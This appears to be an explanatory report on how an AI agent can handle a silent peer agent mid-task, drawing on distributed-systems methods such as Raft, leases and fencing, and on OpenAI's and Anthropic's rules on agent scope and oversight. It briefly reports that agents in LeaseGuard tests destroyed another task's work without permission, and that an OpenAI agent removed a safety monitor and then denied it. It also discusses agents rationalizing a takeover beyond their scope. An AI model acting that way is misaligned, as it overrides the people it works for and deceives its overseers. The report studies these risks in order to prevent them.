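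Measurements suggest that the time agents take to do their work has a heavy tail. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that only 4.9% of Claude's tool calls took longer than a minute, but these calls made up 92% of the total time spent on tools. If the times had been exponential, with the same share above a minute, those calls would have made up only about 20%. Whole agents can go quiet for much longer than a tool call. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which examined 35,037 production sessions, reports pauses ranging from seconds to hours, including overnight waits. These measurements combine very different tasks, so if A knows what B is doing, it may be less uncertain about how long B will take.

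Engineers often set timeouts from past reply times alone. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout to the time by which 99.9% of calls have finished. In the example, the timeout would be 69 minutes for exponential reply times and about five hours for heavy-tailed ones. This method works well for calls that a service makes millions of times, but A has seen few migrations, if any, so it has to guess how long the rare slow ones take.

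A wrong guess can cause large losses. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) looks for strategies that benefit from an accurate probability distribution but keep a worst-case guarantee if the distribution is wrong. The guarantees apply to the ordinary ski-rental problem, in which buying too early does no damage, so they don't cover damage to the database.

### The cost of checking

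While A waits, it needs a way to learn that B has finished. The simplest is to poll, or check at regular intervals. Each check usually requires a model call, and the results accumulate in A's history, which the model must reread at the next check.

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, used a simulation to measure how many tokens an agent uses while waiting for a job to finish. They tested one small model on jobs that lasted from 10 minutes to 24 hours. An agent that checked every 15 minutes and kept its whole history used 273 tokens for a 10-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour job. When the agent saw only the current status at each check, it used 11,881 tokens for the 24-hour job. When a plain script watched the job and called the agent once, at the end, the agent used about 205 tokens however long the job took.

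In Hunt and colleagues' own system, an agent writes what it is waiting for on a shared task board and then stops running. A second model reads the board and wakes the agent when the event happens. The system used about 920 tokens however long the wait was, more than the script, but agents can describe what they are waiting for in ordinary language. In a separate test, the second model never woke the wrong agent but missed 9 of 250 events. An agent relying on it alone would have waited forever in those nine cases, so A should set a timeout even if something else is supposed to wake it.

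If nothing can wake A, it should choose an interval between checks that suits the job. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions that one coding harness gives its model. Under these instructions, the model should wait for an automated test run of about 8 minutes by sleeping for about 270 seconds twice instead of 60 seconds eight times. It should not poll for work if the harness will restart the model automatically.

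### Asking again without making things worse

Checking a task list creates no work for B, but a query may start a new model call on B's side. If B is slow because it or its model provider is overloaded, repeated queries add to the load. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because the client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a request passes through five layers and each tries three times, the database at the bottom receives 3⁵ = 243 times the normal load.

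The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the client waits longer after each attempt, typically twice as long, up to some maximum. If A first queries B after 1 minute and then doubles the gap each time, it sends queries at minutes 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. It therefore sends five queries in the first hour, compared with sixty if it sent one every minute.

Backoff alone doesn't help if many clients fail together and all follow the same schedule, because they will also return together. Engineers therefore add jitter, a random change to each delay. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test in which the main model provider failed and 100 requests moved to a backup provider at the same moment, exceeding its rate limit. With a fixed delay between attempts, such as 2 seconds, the requests kept arriving together and the whole system crashed. The fix was to make each request wait min(30, 2^*a* +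 *u*) seconds after attempt *a*, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The next run, of 750 requests, finished without a dropped connection.

In *What is Backoff For?* (2022), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that backoff helps in a long overload only if it reduces the total work. It does so when a few clients each wait for one request to finish before sending the next. When new clients keep arriving, each makes its first attempt without knowing about the overload, and backoff only postpones the retries. Backoff can therefore reduce the load from a single agent waiting on B, but not from an orchestrator that keeps starting new agents.

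Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) gives retry storms as a common example. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced such a failure in software that runs language models. Calls arrived at 60% of the system's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on a call after 120 seconds and retried it up to three times.

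Without retries, the system recovered 8 to 9 minutes after the burst, but with them it answered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. By then each call was making up to four attempts, which raised the load from 60% of capacity to as much as 240%. When abandoned attempts were cancelled, clients still received answers to only 12–38% of the later calls. A limit on retries restored service but left many calls from the burst unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress for the same call delivered every answer, though some came late.

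This suggests that when following up, A should ask about the existing migration and give its task number. If A resends the original request, B may start the job a second time.

### How well language models time their waits

A language model has no internal clock. It can look up the time with a tool, but it has to estimate how long something will take from its general knowledge and whatever records it has. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn to make such estimates. The researchers simulated three commands on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The commands took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average, with moderate random variation. In each round the model could sleep for a chosen time or check whether the command had finished, and it saw how its earlier attempts had gone.

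The score was the number of checks multiplied by exp(delay ÷ actual duration), where the delay was the time between the command finishing and the model finding out. Lower scores were better. Checking twice instead of once doubled the score, and so did a delay equal to 69% of the command's duration. Over 12 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them. GPT-5.1 did well from the start. Qwen3-Next slept for 60 seconds every time, which happened to be long enough.

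This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the prompt told the models to start with a cautious guess and then cut their successful waits by 10–20%. In a longer run, another model, Kimi K2, shortened its waits for a service restart from 90 to 45 seconds. It then took its own shorter waits as a sign that the system had become faster and chose 40 seconds, although the average restart had taken 45 seconds throughout. Every command also finished, so no model had to decide that an answer wasn't coming.

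*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests longer waits for less predictable events. Its 100 tasks, set on 10 imitation websites, include watching a share price and applying for a job when a suitable one appears. Each lasts up to 10 minutes. In 20 of them the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

Each agent had one of two waiting tools. The first, `sleep`, pauses for a time that the model chooses. The second, `wait_for`, takes a timeout and a description of the event to wait for. It compares the page with earlier versions about once a second, and calls the model only to judge whether a new change is the event. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, including a second run with tasks stretched to 40 minutes.

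| Task length and tool | Success | Median cost | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, `sleep` | 68% | $1.17 | 42 s |
| 10 minutes, `wait_for` | 75% | $0.23 | 52 s |
| 40 minutes, `sleep` | 56% | $4.65 | 39 s |
| 40 minutes, `wait_for` | 69% | $0.48 | 55 s |

Agents with `sleep` often paused for only 5–10 seconds at a time, or not at all, which made them expensive. They also gave up early. In the 10-minute tests where nothing happened, GPT-5.4 kept watching to the end 70% of the time with `sleep` and 95% with `wait_for`, which leaves the watching to software. Most of its failures with `sleep` in the 40-minute tests also came from stopping too soon. SentinelBench always rewards patience when nothing happens, but an agent that waits the same way on a dead peer waits needlessly, so a high score doesn't show that an agent knows when to stop.

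GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting in these tests, and stronger models have since appeared. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three of them on 222 tasks, including programming, research and computer use. They asked each agent to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the researchers swapped the harnesses of Astra and Fable, most of the gap remained, so the gap came mainly from the models.

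The agents were worse at forecasting how long a task would take them. Their estimates before starting a task with no set time were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and usually too high. Even Astra, which was so good at keeping to requested times, missed by a factor of 2.9. Earlier models had a similar bias. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5 typically overestimated its own task times about sixfold.

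Errors of this size would change A's decision. If A estimated B's average reply time at 30 minutes instead of 10, it would wait for the engineer in every case under the exponential calculation. If A estimated the average at a third of the true value, it would take over after about 24 minutes, when 44% of silent agents would still be alive. These experiments concern agents' estimates of their own work, and A knows even less about B's speed, tools and workload than about its own.

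Agents judge elapsed time much better from records than by intuition. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a finished task had taken, agents that could see timestamps and other time cues gave estimates close to the truth. Without those cues, the typical error rose to a factor of about 2.6 for Fable and Astra and 5.4 for Sol. A harness can therefore help A by recording when B started and how long similar migrations took. It can also calculate the timeout and wake A when the time is up, leaving A free to do other work. Managing several tasks at once is a separate skill, and *AsyncTool* (2026) found that models performed clearly worse when tool results came late and they had to switch between tasks.

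## Taking over another agent's work safely

Suppose the engineer has told A to finish the migration if B stays silent for an hour, and the hour has passed. A has permission, but B may only be slow and could start writing to the same tables again at any moment. The danger is a split brain, in which two agents both act as if they are in charge. A safe takeover must work even if B is still running. Databases and file systems have the same problem when a machine goes silent, and engineers have developed several ways of handling it.

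### Electing a new leader

Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, describe Raft, a method for keeping the same log of commands on several servers. One server, the leader, puts the commands in order, and the others, called followers, copy them. The leader also sends regular heartbeats. If it falls silent, the followers replace it as follows:

1. Each follower waits for a timeout that it has picked at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. One follower's timeout usually runs out before the others'.
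2. That follower becomes a candidate. It starts a new term (a numbered period that can have at most one leader), votes for itself and requests votes from the other servers.
3. Each server votes only once per term, for the first candidate that asks. It refuses if its own log is more up to date than the candidate's.
4. A candidate becomes leader if it gets votes from more than half of the whole cluster, not just of the servers that answer. It then sends heartbeats, which stop the others from starting elections.
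5. If no candidate gets a majority, each waits for a new random timeout and tries again in a higher term.

A follower can therefore start an election when it only suspects that the leader has failed, but it cannot lead until a majority of servers has voted for it. In a cluster of five, it needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least one server, and that server votes only once per term, so two candidates cannot both win in the same term.

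The old leader may still be running. Suppose a network fault cuts off the old leader and one follower from the other three servers, which elect a replacement. Two servers then act as leader. But a leader may carry out a command only after a majority of the five servers has stored it, so the old leader can accept commands but not complete them. When the connection returns, the old leader receives the new leader's higher term number and steps down, and the new leader's entries replace the old leader's unfinished ones.

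A single follower with a bad connection cannot easily force out a healthy leader, because servers that have just heard from a leader ignore requests for votes.

Bad timing can delay Raft but cannot make the servers carry out conflicting commands. Ongaro and Ousterhout measured the delay by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server cluster. When all the servers used the same timeout, they kept splitting the vote, and replacing the leader consistently took more than 10 seconds. Spreading the timeouts over 5 milliseconds cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds.

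A and B cannot do this on their own. A majority of two is two, so A could never win an election while B is silent. More generally, Gray and Lamport (2004) state in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* that, without strict guarantees about timing, agreement needs 2*F* + 1 processes to survive the failure of any *F* of them, so surviving one failure takes three. It is more practical to use a lock service, a program that records which agent owns each task. The service can run on three or five servers that use Raft, so that it survives a crash, while A and B only send it requests.

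### Leases and the holder that wakes up

If the lock service lists B as the owner until B releases the migration, a crash will block the work forever. The usual remedy is a lease, an exclusive right to a task or resource that expires unless the holder renews it.

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced time-limited leases for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. While a workstation held a lease on a file, nobody could change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation became unreachable, a waiting change went ahead when the lease expired. Gray and Cheriton favoured leases of about 10 seconds, which kept these delays short. For files that only one workstation used, leases of this length still removed about 90% of the traffic needed to check that copies were current.

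B could hold a 10-minute lease on the migration and renew it every few minutes. If B crashed, A could take the lease within 10 minutes. A would not have to work out whether B had crashed, because B's software would be built to stop when the lease ran out.

A lease can still cause a premature takeover if the engineer pauses B. B stops renewing the lease while it is paused, so the lease expires and the lock service gives the migration to A. To prevent this, whoever pauses B must also put a hold on the task in the lock service.

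Leases also depend on clocks. If B's clock runs slow or the service's clock runs fast, B may keep working after the service has given the lease to A. The opposite errors only waste time. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the holder subtract the message delay and an allowance for clock error from its lease. With a 10-minute lease, a delay of 5 seconds and an allowance of 10 seconds, B would stop after 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

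Even with perfect clocks, B may fail to stop in time. Kleppmann explains in *How to do distributed locking* (2016) that a program can freeze without detecting it, for example while it clears unused data from memory, and that such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes. Networks can also delay messages, by about 90 seconds in one well-known incident. AI agents have further causes of delay. For example, B's model might choose a command while the lease is valid, but the harness might run it only after a long wait for a person's approval.

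Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises with each new holder of the lease. The holder attaches its number to every write, and the storage system rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. The table applies his example to the migration.

| Time | What happens | Database without fencing | Database with fencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | B gets a lease until 10:10, with token 33 | | |
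| 10:09 | B checks that its lease is valid and prepares to write a batch of rows, then freezes | | |
| 10:10 | The lease expires, and A gets a new one with token 34 | | |
| 10:12 | A converts the same rows | Accepts the write | Accepts the write and stores 34 as the highest token |
| 10:15 | B wakes up and sends the batch it prepared at 10:09 | Overwrites A's rows | Rejects the write, because 33 is lower than 34 |

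B did check its lease before writing, but the freeze came between the check and the write. Extra checks by B can't close that gap, so the database has to do the checking.

The numbers must rise so that the database can tell which holder is newer. Kleppmann criticises Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, partly because it identifies holders by random values. Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusion.

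Most databases have no built-in check for fencing tokens, but the company could add one. It could store the current token in a single-row table and run each batch of changes in a transaction (a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all). The transaction would lock that row, compare its own token with the stored one, and stop if the stored one was higher. A should write 34 into the row before it checks how far the migration has got. Otherwise, B may convert another batch after A checks, and A will start from outdated information.

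Fencing is worth the effort only for some tasks. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent duplicate work from locks that protect data. If A and B both draft the release notes, the company pays for some wasted computing, so a simple lease is enough. If they both convert customer records, they can corrupt the data, so the migration needs fencing.

### Making repeated work harmless

Fencing stops B's later writes, but A still doesn't know what B had already done. B may have converted a batch and crashed before recording it. If A repeats the batch, the result depends on whether the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

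Suppose the old layout stores prices in dollars and the new one stores them in cents. If the migration multiplies each price by 100 in place, a $25 item becomes 2,500 after one run and 250,000 after two. If it leaves the old column unchanged and sets a new column to 100 times the old value, the new column holds 2,500 however many times the migration runs. A can then redo any batch it is unsure about.

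Raft relies on the same property. A follower may store a log entry and crash before confirming that it did, so the leader sends the entry again. Ongaro and Ousterhout explain that the follower finds the entry already in its log and ignores the copy.

But an idempotent operation can still do harm if it arrives late. Suppose A finishes the migration, the company switches to the new layout, and a customer changes an address there. If B then resumes and copies the same record from the old table again, it overwrites the new address with the old one. Repeating the copy is safe only until the new record is edited, so A needs fencing as well.

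Idempotency is also harder to achieve outside the database. If the migration emails each customer, A and B can keep a shared list of sent messages, and A can skip those on the list. But if B crashed after sending a message and before adding it to the list, A will send it again. The email service could prevent this by accepting a unique number with each message and refusing duplicates, as long as A and B use the same number for the same message.

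### Why a participant may have to wait

Some work cannot stop halfway. Suppose the migration gives every customer a new account number, and a separate billing database must adopt the new numbers at the same moment as the customer database. The standard method for this is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport describe in detail. It uses a coordinator, in this case B, and works roughly like this:

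1. B asks both databases to prepare. Each makes its changes provisionally, saves them so that they will survive a crash, and promises that it can make them permanent.
2. If both promise, B records a decision to commit and tells both databases to make the changes permanent. If either refuses or takes too long, B tells both to undo them.

If B disappears, the billing database's options depend on how far it has got. Teradata's *In-Doubt Resolution*, which documents one commercial database, distinguishes three cases.

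| When B disappears | What the billing database does |
|---|---|
| Before the billing database has promised | Undoes its changes |
| After it has promised, but before it hears the decision | Waits |
| After it has received and recorded the order to commit | Finishes committing |

In the middle case, B may have told the customer database to commit just before disappearing, or it may have decided to undo everything. The billing database has received the same messages either way, so neither committing nor undoing is safe. Waiting can hold up other programs that need the affected data. According to Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions*, Oracle's database blocks both reads and writes of that data until the transaction is resolved.

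Appointing a new coordinator can create a split brain, in which two processes both claim to be the coordinator. Gray and Lamport point out that a classic textbook does not explain what a database should do then, and that preventing this situation is as hard as the original problem. Their method, Paxos Commit, replaces the single coordinator with a group that decides by majority. With three coordinators, any two can finish the job.

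Many systems also let a participant stop waiting and make a heuristic decision, which Micro Focus' *Managing heuristic decisions* defines as a unilateral choice to commit or undo the changes without first learning the common outcome. In practice, this is a guess. IBM's *Results of a heuristic rollback* describes a wrong guess, in which the participant undoes its changes and releases its locks before the coordinator's order to commit arrives. One database has then committed the transaction while another has undone it, as HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions* explains. In the example, the customer database would use the new account numbers and the billing database the old ones, so the company could no longer match invoices to customers.

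Repairing the damage usually takes manual work. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* explains that an automatic repair would require knowledge of what the data mean in the programs involved. Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions* advises administrators to force a decision only under certain conditions, for example if nobody can repair the underlying failure in an acceptable time. Even then, they should normally consult the administrators of the other databases, because a wrong decision can cause inconsistencies that are hard to trace.

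If A takes over from B at this stage, it should look for the decision B recorded instead of guessing. If B recorded a commit, A can tell both databases to commit. If there is no record, A can tell both to undo their changes, but only after making sure B cannot resume and record a commit. If A cannot read B's records, it has to wait or ask the engineer.

### How a 43-second disconnection cost GitHub a day

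GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows how much harm a takeover can do even when the machines follow the election rules. During routine maintenance on the evening of 21 October, the code-hosting company's main data centre on the US East Coast lost its connection to the network hub there for 43 seconds.

GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to decide which database servers accepted writes. Copies of it ran in several places and used Raft to agree on decisions. When the main data centre lost its connection, the copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority and began reassigning writes to West Coast servers. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started sending their writes to those servers.

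But the East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 such writes. Each coast now held data that the other lacked, so engineers could not simply switch back. Raft had kept the copies of Orchestrator in agreement, but it did not govern the databases' own writes, which could succeed on one coast without reaching the other.

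Applications on the East Coast now had to send their database requests across the country, and they could not cope with the delay. By the time engineers understood the problem, the West Coast databases had taken more than half an hour of new writes. The engineers were unwilling to discard those writes, so they accepted a longer outage. They paused some services, restored databases of several terabytes from backups, and waited for the copies to catch up.

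GitHub took 24 hours and 11 minutes after the fault to restore full service, about 2,000 times as long as the disconnection had lasted. It first had to clear a backlog of more than five million notifications to other systems, about 200,000 of which expired before they could be delivered. GitHub said it had lost no user data, though staff were still reconciling some writes by hand.

A one-minute timeout would have prevented the incident, but it would also have lengthened every outage in which a data centre really had failed. GitHub instead planned to reconfigure Orchestrator, which had "behaved as configured", so that it could no longer move this role between regions. Orchestrator could still hold elections within a region, which GitHub considered generally safe.

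A valid election settles who may take over, but the successor may still lack some of its predecessor's work, and the rest of the system may not be able to function under it. A could have the engineer's permission, a current lease and the highest fencing token, and still do serious damage. Suppose B kept a list of rows it had failed to convert, but only in its own working memory. A would see that B had been through every table, declare the migration finished and deploy software that cannot read those rows. Before taking over, A should check the data directly, find out which other programs depend on B, and make sure it can undo its first steps.

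### How current agent tools assign tasks

Claude Code's agent teams, which are still experimental, share a list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed. The lead agent can assign a task, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next free one. A teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Anthropic says the harness locks a file during each claim so that two teammates cannot take the same task at once.

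This lock protects only the claiming of tasks. It does not stop two teammates from editing the same file, so users have to divide the files among teammates. The documentation mentions no expiry for claims. If a task looks stuck, the user can correct its status by hand or tell the lead to nudge the teammate. The lead can also reassign work. Unlike a Raft leader, the lead cannot be replaced, because one session remains the lead for as long as the team exists.

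The lead normally ends a teammate's session by sending a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept or refuse with an explanation. This protects a teammate that is busy with something important, but a teammate that has hung can't answer the request. The user can stop a teammate directly.

The locks on Cursor's shared file slowed agents down, and some agents changed the file without holding a lock. Lin replaced the locks with a rule closer to fencing, under which a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. An agent that resumes with an outdated copy therefore cannot overwrite newer entries. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks. Cursor later separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out.

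*Before the Pull Request* (2026), a study of how coding agents coordinate, introduces grite, a tool whose leases are only advisory. According to the paper, grite cannot enforce coordination on an agent that ignores it.

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) enforces leases with software that sits between an agent and its tools. Each lease names the task that owns a resource, such as a file or a running process, and includes a way to check that the owner is healthy. An agent that wants to destroy or replace a healthy owner's resource needs explicit permission for that act, not just general permission to run commands. Without it, the software may tell the agent to wait or offer an alternative, such as working in a temporary folder.

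The researchers tested this on 60 scenarios in which a new task needed something that another task was using. Two small models, told to preserve existing work, still displaced a healthy owner without permission in 73.3% of runs, but never did so with LeaseGuard. LeaseGuard also raised the share of runs in which the new task succeeded and the existing one survived from 21.7% to 91.7%. A simple lock that made agents take turns gave the same results as no protection, because an agent could still destroy the other's work when its turn came.

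The models had only 0.6 and 2 billion parameters and chose from a fixed list of actions, so the 73.3% is weak evidence about the best current agents. The blocking does not depend on the model's ability, as long as every action passes through LeaseGuard. An agent with direct access to a command line could bypass it. Zhu and colleagues also found that LeaseGuard failed to protect a healthy owner that had missed a renewal. They suggest checking the owner's health before reassigning an expired lease, but A would then again have to tell a slow agent from a stopped one.

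### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

These methods work best when every harmful action would have to go through one system that can refuse it. A database can check a fencing token, but agents also send emails, place orders and use websites that don't check one. If B might still take actions like these, A can take over safely only after someone removes B's access, for example by cancelling its passwords and keys. This is a more drastic form of fencing, and only the engineer has the authority to do it.

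AI agents also often have no group that is entitled to vote. A Raft majority has authority because the people who run the cluster chose its members and gave them that power. If A asked three other agents whether it should take over, and all three agreed, A would have no more permission than before. The leader election in *AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark for groups of language models, tests only whether models can coordinate. Agents exchange messages, then each answers whether it is the leader, and the group succeeds if exactly one says yes.

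The deepest difference is that an AI agent can misunderstand the task as well as misjudge why another agent is silent. Raft assumes that servers may stop but otherwise follow the rules correctly, and every server carries out the same commands in the same order, so a new leader continues exactly where the old one stopped. A might interpret the migration differently from B. Suppose the engineer told B privately to keep the records of closed accounts, but the task list says only "migrate customer data". A could hold a valid lease, use the right token and convert every row exactly once, and still delete records that the company needs without the lock service or the database detecting an error.

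Raft's rule that a candidate's log must be up to date suggests a partial remedy. A should take over only if it has B's instructions, a record of B's decisions and a list of the tables B finished. Restarting B may be better than replacing it, if the harness can do so. In Claude Code, for example, a message from another agent can revive some teammates that have stopped running, and Anthropic says Claude Code restores any saved conversation. With its conversation restored, B would still have the instruction about closed accounts.

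## What developers' written rules permit a blocked agent to do

Even if A could finish the migration safely, it would still need permission. If the engineer has told A what to do when B goes silent, A can follow that instruction. Otherwise A has to rely on its developer's general rules. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec.

OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare an agent to a consultant who may do only the work, and incur only the costs, that the client has agreed to. OpenAI (2025) spelled out these rules in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version, published on 29 October 2026, with the earlier text and found many passages moved or reworded but the approach much the same. The 2025 text is therefore still a good guide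 to what OpenAI wants, though the exact wording may have changed.

### The scope of autonomy

An agent that asked about every step of a long job would be of little use. OpenAI therefore requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do without asking. This scope of autonomy defines:

- which sub-goals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data accessed, and how to weigh them against each other
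- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

A product's design can set the scope, or the agent can agree on it with the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, and asks the user to confirm.

OpenAI also recommends recording the scope in a form that software can check. The engineer in the migration example never wrote such a record, but with OpenAI's suggested fields it might look like this:

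| Field | A's scope |
|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Deployment tool, test servers, database account |
| Latest time | 18:00 today |
| Maximum cost | $100 |
| Limits on tools | Read the live tables, but write only to test copies |
| Further details | Deploy the new release once the migration is complete. Ask before changing anything else |

Under this scope, A may test the release on a copy of the database but may not convert a live table, even if its account technically allows it.

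An agent must stay within the scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest. Only the original user or developer can widen it. If the agent cannot finish the task within the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it should tell the user and ask for approval. So even if A is right that the engineer would want the release out today, it cannot take over unless the engineer approves. Under a similar passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the newest version, a model may consider what a user would want after more thought, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

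Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Some activities need explicit authorization whatever the scope, including hacking, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents. An agent that delegates work must make sure that its sub-agents, and any sub-agents they start, keep to the same scope and obey later changes to it, including orders to stop.

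### Side effects inside the scope

Even when an agent has permission to do a job, OpenAI wants it to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and to avoid lasting harm that the user didn't expect. OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending emails, deleting files, gaining wider access to a system and delegating work.

OpenAI prefers steps that the agent can easily undo itself to steps that the user would have to undo. A can quickly delete a test copy, but if A damages a live table, the engineer has to restore the table from a backup, if that is possible. Before an irreversible step, the agent should reduce the harm that a failure or sudden shutdown could cause. It can back up the data, try the step out first, and record what it has done and how to reverse it.

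Sometimes a reversible step achieves nearly the same result. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, and the agent suggests archiving them instead.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this guidance as considerations for unclear cases, which the model should balance against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly. A could therefore accept a small side effect, such as a few dollars of extra computing, to save an hour. But OpenAI allows no exceptions to the limits of the scope.

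### What changed in October 2026

The newest version demotes the rule on side effects from a root rule, which nobody can override, to a user-level rule, which a user can override only with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. In the migration example, the engineer could tell A to accept irreversible changes for the sake of speed, but A could not infer this permission from a tight deadline.

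According to Mowshowitz, the newest version also adds an instruction that models not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. If A may not convert live tables, it may not start a new agent to convert them either.

Under a new section on human oversight, models should support correction and shutdown and make their actions easy for people to follow. They must also treat side effects as real, even in tests, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). A should therefore not convert a table on the assumption that the database is probably a test system.

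Cornelißen also describes an example that shows the limits of a standing permission. An agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The permission covered routine payments, and the new details make this one unusual. By the same reasoning, an agent that routinely deploys releases should ask before deploying one if another agent went silent halfway through preparing it.

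Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because every consideration supports the same answer. A silent peer can be a difficult case, because an agent's aim of finishing the user's task can conflict with the limits on what it is allowed to do.

The rules describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what agents do. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the Spec was updated, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

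### What the rules imply when a peer is silent

OpenAI's rules on autonomy and side effects do not deal with a peer that stops answering, so the conclusions here are inferences.

B's silence gives A no permission. Only the original user or developer can widen A's scope, and B is neither. Even a message from B would not be enough if the harness delivered it as tool output, because OpenAI gives tool outputs no authority of their own. For the same reason, a status server's listing of B as unreachable gives A information but no instruction. A person with authority can delegate some of it to a tool's output, so if the engineer has told A to take its assignments from the shared task list, an entry there could assign A the migration. If the engineer doesn't answer a request for approval, A still doesn't have approval.

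A missed deadline doesn't expand what A may do, and the shutdown timer limits it further. Suppose A did have permission to convert tables until 18:00, and at 17:40 it reached a table that takes 40 minutes. If A started, it would have to stop with the table half converted, so it would do better to leave the table alone and write down where the work stands. If the engineer has told A to take over after an hour of silence, A may do so once the hour ends, but only because the engineer approved this in advance.

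A may be allowed to use a substitute for B's work. Under the scope in the table, A can run the migration on a copy without asking, as long as it keeps to the time and cost limits. But making the copy has side effects, since it puts customers' personal data in a second place and adds to the load on the live database. If the scope didn't allow A to copy customer records, A could test the software on invented ones.

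The sub-goals an instruction implies are harder to identify. OpenAI lets an agent pursue goals that the user has stated directly or that follow logically from the instructions. A could argue that its instructions require it to finish the migration, because the software it has to deploy needs the new layout. That argument is flawed because the engineer gave the migration to B, and the release doesn't depend on which agent finishes it. The argument would be stronger if the engineer had only told A to get the new software running, without mentioning B. Constantin reports that under the newest version of the rules, models should grasp what people want rather than follow instructions word for word. This helps A notice that the engineer cares about the data as well as the release date, but it also makes it easier for A to rationalize taking over the migration.

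Orders to stop raise a similar problem. If an orchestrator assigned work to both agents and then stopped the whole job, the order would bind both. If the engineer stopped only B, the rule on sub-agents wouldn't settle whether A may continue B's work, because A is not B's sub-agent. The new section on oversight suggests that A may not. If a person stops a migration and another agent resumes it, the person has lost control of the migration, even if nobody told the second agent to stop.

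### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character. The constitution, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to lose less time, for example by sending a question while it continues other work, or by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Claude should take the most care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

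The constitution also says that when Claude meets an obstacle such as a refused permission, it should be wary of reasoning that a safeguard doesn't apply, and that it may simply report that it can't do the task as specified. If an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report of the approval, not as the approval itself.

Anthropic's 2025 framework for trustworthy agents gives an example of when an agent should pause. If an agent managing a company's expenses finds that the company is paying for too many software subscriptions, the company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations first.

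The two companies' rules lead A to similar behaviour through different reasoning. Neither lets A take over the live migration just because B is silent. The rules differ more on steps that nobody has mentioned. If the engineer never mentioned copying the database, an agent following OpenAI's rules would first consider whether a copy falls within the agreed scope, which can be implicit. An agent following Anthropic's constitution would give more weight to being able to delete the copy afterwards.

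### Arguments for caution

An agent's scope can't cover every step it might need to take. Under a conservative default, an agent that isn't sure it may take a step asks instead of taking it. The case for this default depends heavily on whether the step can be undone. Suppose A's scope mentions neither of two options. A could run the migration on a copy of the database, which it can undo, or finish the migration on the live tables, deleting the old columns with no backup.

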